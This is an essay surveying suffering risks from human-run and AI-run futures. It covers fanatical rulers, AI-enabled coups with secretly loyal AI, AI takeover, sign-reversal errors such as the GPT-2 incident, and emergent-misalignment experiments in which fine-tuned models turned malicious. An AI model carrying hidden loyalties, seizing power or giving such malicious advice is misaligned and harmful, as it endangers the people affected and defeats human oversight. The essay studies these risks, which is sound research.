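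An Effective Altruism Forum commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that mass violence can also come from confident mainstream ideologies that see themselves as benevolent. The commenter's example was the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. If the commenter is right, looking for people who seem fanatical would miss some of the danger.

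Althaus et al. estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people could reasonably count as fanatics, but the estimate relies mostly on surveys about support for violence, many of them 10 to 20 years old. They consider only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan to have clearly fanatical governments, and these three produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output. Fanaticism can also be a handicap. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But a fanatical government that could not develop advanced AI might still steal it.

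Fanatics with aligned AI could watch everyone and punish anyone they chose. They might go on finding victims even after defeating all their original enemies, because members of such movements often compete to show loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and condemning more people, as in Mao's Cultural Revolution. Even if fanatics controlled only 1% of the reachable universe, the suffering could be astronomical.

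### Whether cruel people get power

Althaus and Baumann name many dictators who clearly showed malevolent traits, including Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and Nicolae Ceaușescu. They think malevolent people may also be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Narcissists and Machiavellians in particular often crave power or fame, and their traits may help them get it.

The link is probably weaker for sadism. A struggle for power favours people who want power, and it favours sadists mainly because sadism tends to occur with the other dark traits. A typical ruler who fought hard for the position may be vain and ruthless without enjoying anyone's pain. Such a ruler would not mind if people suffered, which is closer to neglect than to cruelty.

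Psychological studies provide only limited evidence about rulers. Researchers usually measure dark traits with interviews or self-report questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Much of the research on psychopathy uses prisoners, who got caught and are often impulsive. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are callous and manipulative but have enough self-control to avoid detection, so studies of prisoners may miss them.

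Historians and journalists may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good, which would bias the evidence about actual rulers. Political instability and extremist ideology could also explain much of the harm. Still, Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew rose to power in fairly autocratic systems and enacted relatively beneficial policies, which suggests that personality matters. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen the broad conditions that affect the long-term future, such as international conflict and trust in institutions.

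### What obedient AI would change

Every ruler so far has needed other people, such as soldiers, guards, officials and engineers. Some of them might refuse orders or turn on the ruler, so even a brutal ruler has practical reasons to treat some people well. In a comment on Tom Davidson's post *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, one reader made this point about Hitler, who tried to protect his inner circle while he murdered millions of others. A ruler whose AI systems did the work of soldiers, guards, officials and engineers would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

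AI might also make such a regime permanent. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies, not popular protest, removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. With AI, a ruler might live indefinitely or continue as a digital copy, and might need few resources to defend a territory against much stronger neighbours.

People who do not yet control a state could use AI to seize one. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) study this danger in *AI-enabled coups*. Somebody might build AI systems with secret loyalties to particular people, or a small group might gain exclusive access to AI that is capable enough to carry out a coup. Their recommendations include:

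- writing rules for AI systems that forbid them to help with a coup, even if a company executive or government official asks
- auditing systems for secret loyalties
- improving security
- sharing access to AI capabilities more widely

Whether an AI system would help with the coup therefore depends on what it is aligned to. A system that follows all of its operator's instructions would help, while one with firm principles of its own might refuse. A refusal protects people only if the plotters cannot remove those principles, either by retraining the system or by altering a stolen copy.

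A coup could also go wrong for the people who start it. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to control those systems, which would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power itself. Althaus and Baumann similarly expect malevolent leaders of an AI project to take more risks and ignore warning signs. Human malevolence may thus lower p, the chance that alignment succeeds, as well as raise H, the expected suffering if it does.

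### How much a rare motive matters

The number of people who want suffering on a vast scale may well be very small, but it matters less than how much power those people have.

Suppose that a fraction f of people want others to suffer, and that they are r times as likely as anyone else to gain decisive power. Their expected share of power is then

q = fr / (1 − f + fr)

Suppose people who want suffering control a fraction q of all resources, and everyone else causes some suffering as a by-product of using the rest. The people who want suffering cause more of it in total if they cause more than (1 − q)/q times as much per unit of resources.

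| Share of people with the motive | How many times as likely to gain power | Expected share of power | How many times as much suffering they must cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.2% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.3% | 18 |

A very rare motive can therefore matter about as much as one that a tenth of people share, if the people who have it are much better at getting power. It is unclear how much better they are. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that AI may allow people to seize power with little violence, which would make coups more attractive to people who are neither fanatical nor malevolent. It concludes that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt one.

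They put more weight on how much worse the outcome would be, and think cruel rulers might cause orders of magnitude more suffering than even quite flawed people who are neither fanatical nor malevolent. A factor of 20 is possible. If an ordinary economy used 1% of its computing power for programs that suffered, a ruler who used 20% would cause 20 times as much suffering, even if each victim suffered no more intensely. But a ruler who mainly wanted luxury and admiration might use far less than 20%.

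Sharing power widely would not by itself reduce expected suffering. If everyone received an equal share of the universe and 10% of people wanted to build hells, those people would control 10% of it. If one person chosen at random ruled the whole universe, there would be a 10% chance that the ruler wanted to build hells. The expected share controlled by such people is the same in both cases, but if power were shared, the others could forbid the hells or pay people not to build them.

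Other people with power might not stop those who want to cause suffering. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, yet other countries leave it alone partly because it could do them enormous damage. People who doubted that digital minds could feel would have even less reason to protect them. Paying people not to cause suffering could also go wrong, since fanatics may see any compromise as betrayal, and some people might deliberately come to value suffering so that others would pay them more.

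DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction, and anyone who emphasises deliberate cruelty is relying on a small chance of something extremely bad. Althaus and his co-authors think that deliberate harm plausibly accounts for most expected future suffering. But in the comments on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus said he was probably more worried about suffering caused as a by-product than the average person who works on s-risks.

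### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

Davidson leans towards the view that one person using AI to take over the world would be worse than AI taking over by itself. The revised version of his argument, Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, starts from how humans and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas AI developers try to reward only good behaviour. Developers can also watch a system's actions, and even its thinking, far more closely than society can watch a person's.

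The comparison, though, is between the people and AI systems that would actually seize power, rather than average ones. A person who seized power would probably be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, while an AI system would do so only if its training had failed, and it might then have strange or terrible values.

Davidson thinks an AI takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control. They might still have taught it to care about good things. Humans also seem more likely than AI systems to cause suffering out of sadism or revenge, although AI systems might learn cruelty from what people write. Davidson adds, in favour of human rulers, that many of them do terrible things to gain or keep power and would have less reason to do so once nobody could threaten them.

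One commenter on the original post objected that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction, because a human ruler would still want other people around, if only to be loved or feared. Another replied that an all-powerful Hitler could replace most people with AI companions he preferred, and might kill more than 95% of humanity.

For someone who cares mainly about suffering, the risk of extinction does not settle whether a misaligned AI would be worse than a human ruler. An AI that killed everyone might then create many programs that suffer, or none, and a ruler might keep people alive to punish them.

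A stronger objection is that today's well-behaved models are a poor guide to the systems that could take over. Developers increasingly train AI on automatically graded tasks, which reward completing the task rather than being kind. In experiments, systems trained by trial and error have often learned goals that their developers did not intend. Forethought concedes that such training might produce AI that uses the future for things of almost no value to humans. Such an AI would not want to be cruel, but it might not care if its workers suffered.

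An AI that is merely indifferent to suffering might still be more dangerous than a human ruler. Suppose an indifferent AI would cause 10 units of suffering, and a typical human ruler would cause 8 because the ruler sometimes pays for painless methods. If there were a 5% chance that the ruler wanted people to suffer, a human takeover would be worse on average only if this cruel ruler caused more than 48 units, nearly five times as much as the AI.

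Even if a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, human-directed futures might still be better overall, because in many of them no single person takes over. One commenter on the original post said that even control by the US government might not be good. But where many people share power, a cruel person would have to persuade or overcome the others, unlike a lone ruler with obedient AI.

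## Whether reflection would correct human values

Human-directed futures would be much less worrying if people grew out of neglect and cruelty. Someone with an aligned AI system could ask it whether the programs in a warehouse feel pain, or whether the usual arguments for making wrongdoers suffer are sound. With such help, people might learn more, reason better and come to care about every mind that can suffer, in which case alignment would also correct bad values.

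In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say there is some basis for the hope that reflection would correct human values. Much moral disagreement may come from factual mistakes, or from errors in reasoning that people would admit once shown them, and AI should be good at finding both. Wealth might also help. Most selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy, while there is always more good to do, so people a million times richer than today might spend nearly everything on others even if their altruism were weak.

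### Keeping the choice open

Even people who expect slow moral progress have a reason to want humans in charge. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor describes a "naive" argument that some people use to defend work against human extinction. It rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until you know more. The argument is that we should make sure our descendants get to choose, because they will be better placed to judge than we are. If they conclude that preventing suffering matters most, they can leave space alone or settle it very carefully. The argument also supports alignment, since a misaligned AI would take the choice away.

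Gloor replies that this strategy prevents suffering only in the case "where it is least needed". If modest, well-informed altruists control the future, they will avoid most bad outcomes anyway, and most of the danger lies in futures they never control.

Suppose an aligned future contains 1 unit of suffering if people reflect carefully and act on their conclusions, and 20 units if they do not. With a 30% chance of careful reflection, expected suffering is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 20 = 14.3 units, of which 14 come from the futures without it. If misaligned AI would cause 15 units, human control is slightly better. With a 20% chance of careful reflection, expected suffering under human control rises to 16.2 units, which is worse than under misaligned AI. Option value therefore favours human control only if people are likely enough to reflect carefully and act on their conclusions, which Anthis doubted.

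Gloor still gives option value some weight. Later generations will know more about the universe and may find, for example, that there is more preventable suffering elsewhere than we now think.

### Whether people would act on what they learned

A person can want to do good in two ways. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Alice might want to help the poor, believing this is best, but keep doing so even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want to do whatever is best, and change course when she learns more. An AI adviser could overturn her values only if she wanted to do whatever is best, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see little sign that most people want this.

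Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. People may use AI in the same way. Others may not want to do what their wiser selves would do. You might suspect that after thousands of years of thought you would spend the money for your partner's birthday present on strangers, and still buy the present. A good argument would not always work either. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare making one to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

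Wealth has not made people very generous so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Yet 6% might be enough to prevent suffering if painless methods used 5% of the world's resources and people put digital minds ahead of hospitals, universities and every other cause.

Past moral progress may not show that people will eventually correct their values, because enslaved people, women and others who suffered discrimination helped bring it about by protesting and persuading. Chickens and digital minds designed never to complain cannot do this.

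Some people would resist reflection. Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that fanatical ideologies treat doubt as evil, so their followers would refuse any reflection that might change them. People with malevolent traits vary more. Some dislike their urges and would get rid of them if they could, while others regard empathy as a weakness. Althaus also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder of AI safety work, who expects that some people will build AI to promote their religion, "not to help me question it or revise it".

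Long reflection does not always remove the wish to see wrongdoers suffer. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, a careful thinker, held that the blessed in heaven would rejoice in the punishment of the wicked. However, he expected God to do the punishing, which is very different from wanting humans to build a hell.

### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human value is fragile, meaning that the future could be almost worthless if an AI's goals left out just one important part of it. An AI that took no account of boredom, for example, might replay one excellent experience forever. Part of his reasoning is that two goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary situations but very different ones when pursued to extremes.

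In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether this argument condemns other humans too. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss, or with lives spent in a pleasant simulation, and Yudkowsky thinks both would destroy nearly all value. Classical utilitarians want the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering, and with unlimited power they would seek a universe full of bliss. Negative utilitarians are like them in many ways but want only to minimise suffering, so with the same power they would seek an empty universe.

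Carlsmith calls the idea that people would come to agree on values if they thought for long enough "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky argues that reflection would not correct an AI's goals, because a false belief leads to failed predictions but nothing in the world similarly corrects a strange goal. Carlsmith replies that this is equally true of people.

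MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect people's moral views to diverge. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people may be like two walkers who are still close together 10 metres from where they both started, but could be far apart after 100 miles. Some of today's agreement comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Groups that settled different star systems might feel much less such pressure.

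They reach a similar conclusion whether or not objective moral truths exist. If such truths exist, most people will probably find them too alien to want to act on them. If not, people who start from different values have no shared answer to converge on.

Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical side of AI safety, doubts that people could agree even on how to reflect. Dai thinks agreement would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. People also adopt moral views partly to gain status, and seldom admit it because doing so would lower their status. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Dai adds that protecting AI systems' welfare may depend on understanding consciousness. Dai thinks at least one such problem will probably stay unsolved without a pause in AI development, perhaps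 of several decades.

A future can fall short of the best possible one without containing vast suffering. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5–10%. Neither figure is an estimate of how much suffering to expect. The series also models a future's value as a product of factors between zero and one, and *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this leaves out futures with negative value.

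People with different ideas of bliss would be disappointed by one another's ideal worlds, but none of those worlds would have to include suffering. Avoiding vast suffering therefore takes much less agreement than creating an ideal world. Carlsmith also thinks that very many people would use the universe far better than an AI that wanted paperclips would.

People could still disagree about suffering after careful reflection. Someone who considered happiness as important as suffering might judge a vast future very good even if 1% of its inhabitants suffered greatly, as in an example of Gloor's. People might also wrongly conclude, after much thought, that some kind of program cannot feel.

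### When trade would protect victims

If most people never come to care about digital minds, the few who do might still be able to buy protection for them. This would be a moral trade, an exchange that at least one side makes to improve the world, such as buying a caged bird to set it free. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of trade, rather than universal agreement, is the most likely route to a very good future.

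Suppose running a program that suffers saves its owner $2 a year, and a stranger would pay up to $5 a year to end its suffering. Any yearly payment between $2 and $5 leaves both people better off, and the program stops suffering although it had no part in the deal. Advanced AI could find many more such deals and might be able to make the contracts unbreakable.

Trade works best when people want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want to turn the Milky Way into a fairly familiar utopia, while a small group of utilitarians wants all the other galaxies. Both groups can have nearly everything they want. Similarly, people who cared only about the Milky Way might let a small group write the rules for digital minds everywhere else in exchange for very little.

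The price would be much higher if many people wanted as many galaxies as they could get, and a small group might then be unable to pay it.

Trade protects victims only if someone who cares about them has something to offer. It lets people who already care do more for victims, but it does not make anyone else care, so at least a few people would still have to discover which minds suffer.

Those people would also need a share of power. If 1% of people care about digital minds and ten people chosen at random end up in control, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them cares. With a thousand people in control, the chance is over 99.9%. But those who gain power would not be a random sample, and ruthless people may be less likely than others to care.

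A minority that cares about suffering also becomes a target for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources.

Suppose that 2% of all computing power runs programs that suffer, and that trade cuts this to 0.2%. If people then used 0.1% of computing power to carry out threats, and the victims suffered 20 times as intensely, total suffering would be 10% higher than before the trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be worth giving up a lot to prevent such threats, but say they have not studied the problem closely.

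### Building reflection into the AI's target

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligence would do the reflecting for people. It would model each person's mind to work out what that person would want, in Yudkowsky's words, "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share. The values of a person's wiser self could be included even if that person would never take the wiser self's advice.

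An AI that acted only on shared wishes would probably do more to restrain cruelty than to restrain neglect. If a tenth of people still wanted to build a hell after reflection, the AI would not act on their wish because it would clash with everyone else's. But if most people wanted cheap software and only a tenth wanted it not to feel pain, the AI might not act on the wish to prevent that pain.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects that the standard proposal extrapolates only the values of humans who are alive now. Animals and digital minds would matter only as far as those humans, after reflection, cared about them. Moret compares this with extrapolating only men's values, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built the AI. The executive might, on reflection, care about everyone equally, but few people would want to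 depend on it. Moret thinks that animals and digital minds would run a greater risk than the people left out, partly because humans already treat animals badly and digital minds are easy to copy.

Moret would instead count every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including those that come into existence later. If humans still wanted simulated ecosystems after reflection, the AI might start running them. But the simulated animals would count as soon as they existed, and Moret thinks their strong wish not to suffer would almost certainly lead the AI to prevent their suffering.

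If the AI served whatever beings it expected to exist after it acted, it could create huge numbers of minds with simple wishes and satisfy those wishes instead of ours. In Moret's version, the extrapolated wishes of the beings that already exist determine which new ones to create.

Yudkowsky has argued against including animals directly in the extrapolation, because their extrapolated wishes might be very different from ours and because designers who included them would favour people who care about animals over people who don't. Moret replies that even if predators still wanted to hunt, their prey would count too, and thinks that leaving out animals because they have no power is as unfair as leaving out young children.

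How much it matters whose values the AI extrapolates depends on whether reflection leads people to agree. If everyone who reflected reached the same values, it would make no difference whether the AI began with one executive, all humans or all sentient beings. If reflection barely changed people's values, the choice would determine almost everything. Moret points out that anyone who thinks it is important to leave animals out must expect that including them would change what the AI does. But if including them would change what it does, it would be wrong to assume that human values alone would protect animals just as well.

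Designers would also have to decide how to combine the wishes. If 8 billion humans shared the world with a trillion digital minds and each counted equally, humans would have less than 1% of the say. A rule that gave humans half the say would make one human count as much as 125 digital minds. Reflection cannot settle these weights in advance, because the AI needs them to turn everyone's reflection into a decision.

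Gloor's objection to option value also applies here. Designers who did not already care about digital minds would be unlikely to choose a rule that counts all sentient beings. The rule could still make a difference if caring people had influence only for a short time, because it would go on protecting digital minds after most people had lost interest in them.

Moret is not sure that anyone should try this in practice. Campaigning for it might provoke a backlash from people who want AI to serve only humans, which could leave nonhuman beings worse off. The attempt could also end in a near miss, such as an AI that created many digital minds because it valued them but failed to recognise some of their suffering.

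## What misaligned and nearly aligned AI would do

Moret's warning about near misses applies to alignment in general. An AI that half understands what people care about might do more harm than one that ignores it, so the suffering in an AI-directed future depends on how alignment fails. The AI might be indifferent to suffering, as Sauer and Gloor mostly assumed, it might care about a distorted version of what people value, or it might want others to suffer.

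The expected suffering in an AI-directed future, M in the earlier model, is the average over these possibilities. The figures here are invented.

| Kind of misaligned AI | Chance | Suffering | Contribution to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 97% | 10 | 9.7 |
| Distorted concern | 2.9% | 20 | 0.6 |
| Cruel | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

The cruel AI has only one chance in a thousand but accounts for about half of M, which is roughly 20 with it and 10 without it. Suppose alignment has even odds of success and a human-directed future would contain 15 units. Human values are then the main source of suffering risk only if that one chance in a thousand isn't real.

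### Two kinds of near miss

Tomasik explains near misses with two imaginary cases. In one, an AI's makers give it a perfect description of human values and tell it to maximise them. A cosmic ray then changes a plus to a minus in the computer's memory, so the AI minimises them instead. It fills every galaxy it can reach with torment and whatever else people regard as evil. A more accurate description of human values makes the result worse, because the AI can pursue their opposite more precisely.

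Tomasik hopes this case is unrealistic, since error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays. Human sign errors are a little more worrying, although several teams could write the goal independently and compare results. A similar error happened during the 2016 US presidential campaign, when a member of Hillary Clinton's IT staff meant to tell a colleague that a suspicious email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". A reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm, but this one helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account.

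In Tomasik's other case, people ask the AI to fill space with as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the minds it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or other mental illnesses. Because the AI is not aiming at suffering, there would be far less of it for each unit of computing power than after a reversal, but an entire cosmos of such minds would still be terrible.

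In both cases, widening the moral circle, as Anthis proposes, could increase suffering. If the AI reverses human values, persuading people to care about insects adds tormented insects to the future. If the AI builds happy minds badly, caring about animals may increase the number of victims. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than one twenty-eighth as much as a human would then see more suffering in a universe of badly built cow minds than in one of badly built human minds. Concern for digital minds could have an even larger effect.

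Near misses are not clearly worse than indifference. An AI that tries to build happy minds and does it badly may still understand enough to avoid the worst agonies, whereas an indifferent AI would simulate someone being eaten alive if that helped with a calculation. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what sentience is and create much less of it. Tomasik has no firm opinion, but thinks reversals and near-reversals could be bad enough to dominate the comparison even if they are very unlikely.

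Tomasik also thinks that people's values are less likely to drift this far. Human brains are similar, and ordinary instincts would probably keep most people from wanting as much suffering as physics allows. An AI might lack these instincts. However, some people in Althaus's survey would create a hell, so human instincts are not a complete safeguard.

### Whether alignment work makes near misses more likely

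Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no tax at a rate of 0% or 100% and some in between. An AI that nobody tries to align has goals unrelated to human values, so it cannot narrowly miss them, and a perfectly aligned AI does not miss them at all. The risk is highest somewhere in the middle, so whether more alignment work increases the risk depends on which side of the peak we are on.

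A simple formula reproduces the curve. Let h be the chance that the AI's goals concern the things people care about at all, and s the chance that the AI gets them right if they do. The chance of a near miss is then

near miss = h(1 − s)

Suppose alignment work raises h and s together. The chance of a near miss is 16% when both are 20%, peaks at 25% when both are 50%, and falls back to 16% when both are 80%.

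But h may already be high. Everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they intend, and the obvious methods may be enough to point it towards human concerns. Today's language models also learn from human writing. If h is 95% whatever anyone does, more alignment work can only raise s, and every increase in s makes a near miss less likely.

Some AI designs might develop arbitrary goals in training, such as wanting everything they see to be white, so h could be lower than it looks. An AI closer to human values might also create more sentient beings or give its enemies more to threaten. In that case, better alignment would reduce the chance of a near miss without necessarily reducing suffering.

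Gloor repeated the worry about near misses in a comment under Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. Someone who replied doubted that alignment work makes the most dangerous designs more likely. They added that even if some of it does, people are already doing alignment work, so an extra year of it might reduce the risk.

### One chance in a million

Tomasik gives a short calculation to show why reversals matter especially to people who want to prevent suffering. He sets the most suffering that anyone could create in the reachable universe at 1, and supposes that by default the future will contain a millionth of this, or 10⁻⁶.

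An AI that opposed suffering could at best prevent all of it, a gain of 10⁻⁶. If there is a chance ε that the AI's goal gets reversed and it creates the maximum amount of suffering instead, the expected loss is ε × 1. Making the AI oppose suffering therefore increases expected suffering if ε is more than one in a million.

Someone who wants paperclips would lose little from an AI that tried to get rid of them, because most futures contain almost no paperclips compared with how many there could be. Suffering is also rare compared with the possible maximum, so for someone who wants less of it, things can get much worse but only slightly better.

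Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and the break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Concern for suffering does harm if the odds of a reversal are above |
|---|---|
| Tomasik's figures | 1 in 1 million |
| The default future contains a ten-thousandth of the maximum | 1 in 10,000 |
| The AI's concern prevents only a tenth of default suffering | 1 in 10 million |
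| A reversed AI would create 99% as much suffering without the added concern | 1 in 10,000 |

The last row probably best fits someone deciding whether to campaign against suffering. Almost everyone's values already oppose torture, so an AI with those values reversed would be horrific whether or not the campaign succeeded. Tomasik similarly points out that negative and classical utilitarians have the same worst possible world, so a reversed AI of either kind would aim for it. Only an AI that valued happiness and ignored suffering would be safe to reverse.

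The calculation also leaves out what designers could do about ε. They can check for reversals, and people who worry about suffering are the most likely to insist on such checks. Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can study such questions, but he is less sure about trying to write it explicitly into a powerful AI.

### A reversal that happened

A sign error of this kind occurred at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers were using people's ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people liked. The training rewarded text that would get high ratings and penalised the model for moving too far from natural English. Then a change to the code reversed both signs.

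The reward and the penalty were both reversed, so the model kept writing fluent English while it learned to produce whatever people would rate worst. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. The raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

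An ordinary programming mistake caused the incident, which makes Tomasik's example less fanciful. But the incident is little evidence about the odds of a catastrophe, because anyone who read a page of the model's output could see the problem, and the model could only write text. A reversal would be much more dangerous if it appeared only in rare situations, or if the system could hide it.

### Keeping designs away from the worst outcomes

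Even if reversals are very unlikely, designers could try to make sure that no small error leads to the worst outcomes. Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* proposes choosing AI designs that are very different from any design that would cause a hyperexistential outcome, meaning one worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

An AI that contains a complete description of human values, V, fails this test because a single error could turn it into an AI that minimises V. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI could also use V to learn exactly what to threaten it with.

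Yudkowsky first considers a simple fix, in which the designers add a rule that the worst possible event is for a certain meaningless string of characters to appear on a piece of paper. If the AI's goals got reversed, it would cover the universe with pieces of paper bearing that string, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But the AI might notice that the event would never happen if its own goals did not mention it, which would give it a reason to leave the rule out of any successor it built. Yudkowsky suggests that the designers could instead choose an event that would sometimes happen anyway, and make it matter just enough for the AI to spend a little effort preventing it.

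Yudkowsky thinks the better solution is for early systems not to contain a full account of human values. They would carry out limited tasks and avoid all large effects on the world except those their operators had approved. This would also keep them from causing horrors, so they would need no description of torment and would have none to aim at if something reversed their goals.

Yudkowsky does not think the same approach can keep AI away from ordinary catastrophes. He argues that any system powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, so designers can only try hard to prevent errors. Fates worse than death are a much smaller set of outcomes, and he thinks it should be possible to keep AI far from them.

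This advice conflicts with giving an AI the goal of doing what people would want on reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's own proposal, would require an AI to work out everything people care about, including what they most fear. The two are compatible only if the limited systems are built first.

The principle also has a drawback if the AI is indifferent. An AI that knows nothing about suffering cannot choose a painless program over a painful one that uses slightly fewer resources. If such an AI escaped control, the result would be more like the future Gloor feared in 2016 than like a reversal. By the figures in the first table, accepting this risk would still be worthwhile, because moving the one chance in a thousand from the cruel row to the indifferent row would cut M by half.

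### How a language model can turn malicious

Language models are a hard case for Yudkowsky's principle, because they learn about malice and torture from human writing before anyone tries to align them. A little further training can be enough to make a model behave maliciously. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment.

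Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

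Training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. When a model trained on wrong advice about cars was asked for ten quick ways to make money, its list started with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not become misaligned, so the cause was the wrong answers rather than the subject or the extra training.

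How often a model misbehaves depends on the model, the training data and the grader. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues had a model with only 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, some misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice in the training data was wrong, although with code, three-quarters of the data had to be bad.

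They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it gives a model much less information than a written answer. The model still became broadly misaligned, which suggests it drew on something it had already learned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues broke down the model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to become active for a particular kind of text. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and tested the effect of turning each one up or down. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning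 it down made the misaligned models behave better. Several other features with strong effects were related to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that a model learns from its training text to imitate many characters, some of them nasty. A nasty character is more likely to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice makes it act more like that character in other ways too.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a rival account, in which the extra training erodes the model's alignment and it drifts back to an earlier, unaligned state. The two accounts predict the same behaviour, so researchers can tell them apart only by looking inside the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment varies a lot between questions. A model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicted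 which questions it would later answer badly.

### How well the repairs work

Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and retrained it on only 120 examples of secure code, after which about 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Retraining it on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%. Some other kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to normal.

Later results are less reassuring. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly switch models between good and bad behaviour. They concluded that emergent misalignment is itself more fragile than earlier work implied, and that small details of the training data can greatly change the result.

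Developers can also try to prevent the problem during training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods, two of which cut emergent misalignment by about 95% on average. One counteracts the model's internal direction for a bad trait, but it performed very badly when the model learned from rewards. The other mixes carefully chosen safety examples into the training data, and the paper recommends it as the best method so far.

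### Whether this is a taste for cruelty

These experiments weaken the assumption that misaligned AI would be indifferent. The language models had learned malicious characters that no one wanted them to play, and an apparently unrelated fault in the training data was enough to make them act like one. If future AI systems resemble language models, they are more likely to be cruel than an AI with arbitrary goals would be. In the first table, raising the chance of a cruel AI from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise M from about 20 to about 30.

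But a malicious answer is weak evidence of a wish for suffering. Wang and colleagues count a tip about robbing a bank as misaligned, though it shows no pleasure in anyone's pain. The 44 questions test what a model writes, not whether it would give something up to make another being suffer. They also describe the character produced by turning up the toxic persona as comically evil, and some of its lines may be closer to bad fiction than to a plan. An AI that kept up such an act while controlling real systems could still do a great deal of harm.

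The bad training also did not reverse the models' values the way Tomasik's cosmic ray does. Turning up the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while turning up a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code produced more text about gaining control or invading privacy, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Each model had a different mixture of faults, some of which have nothing to do with suffering.

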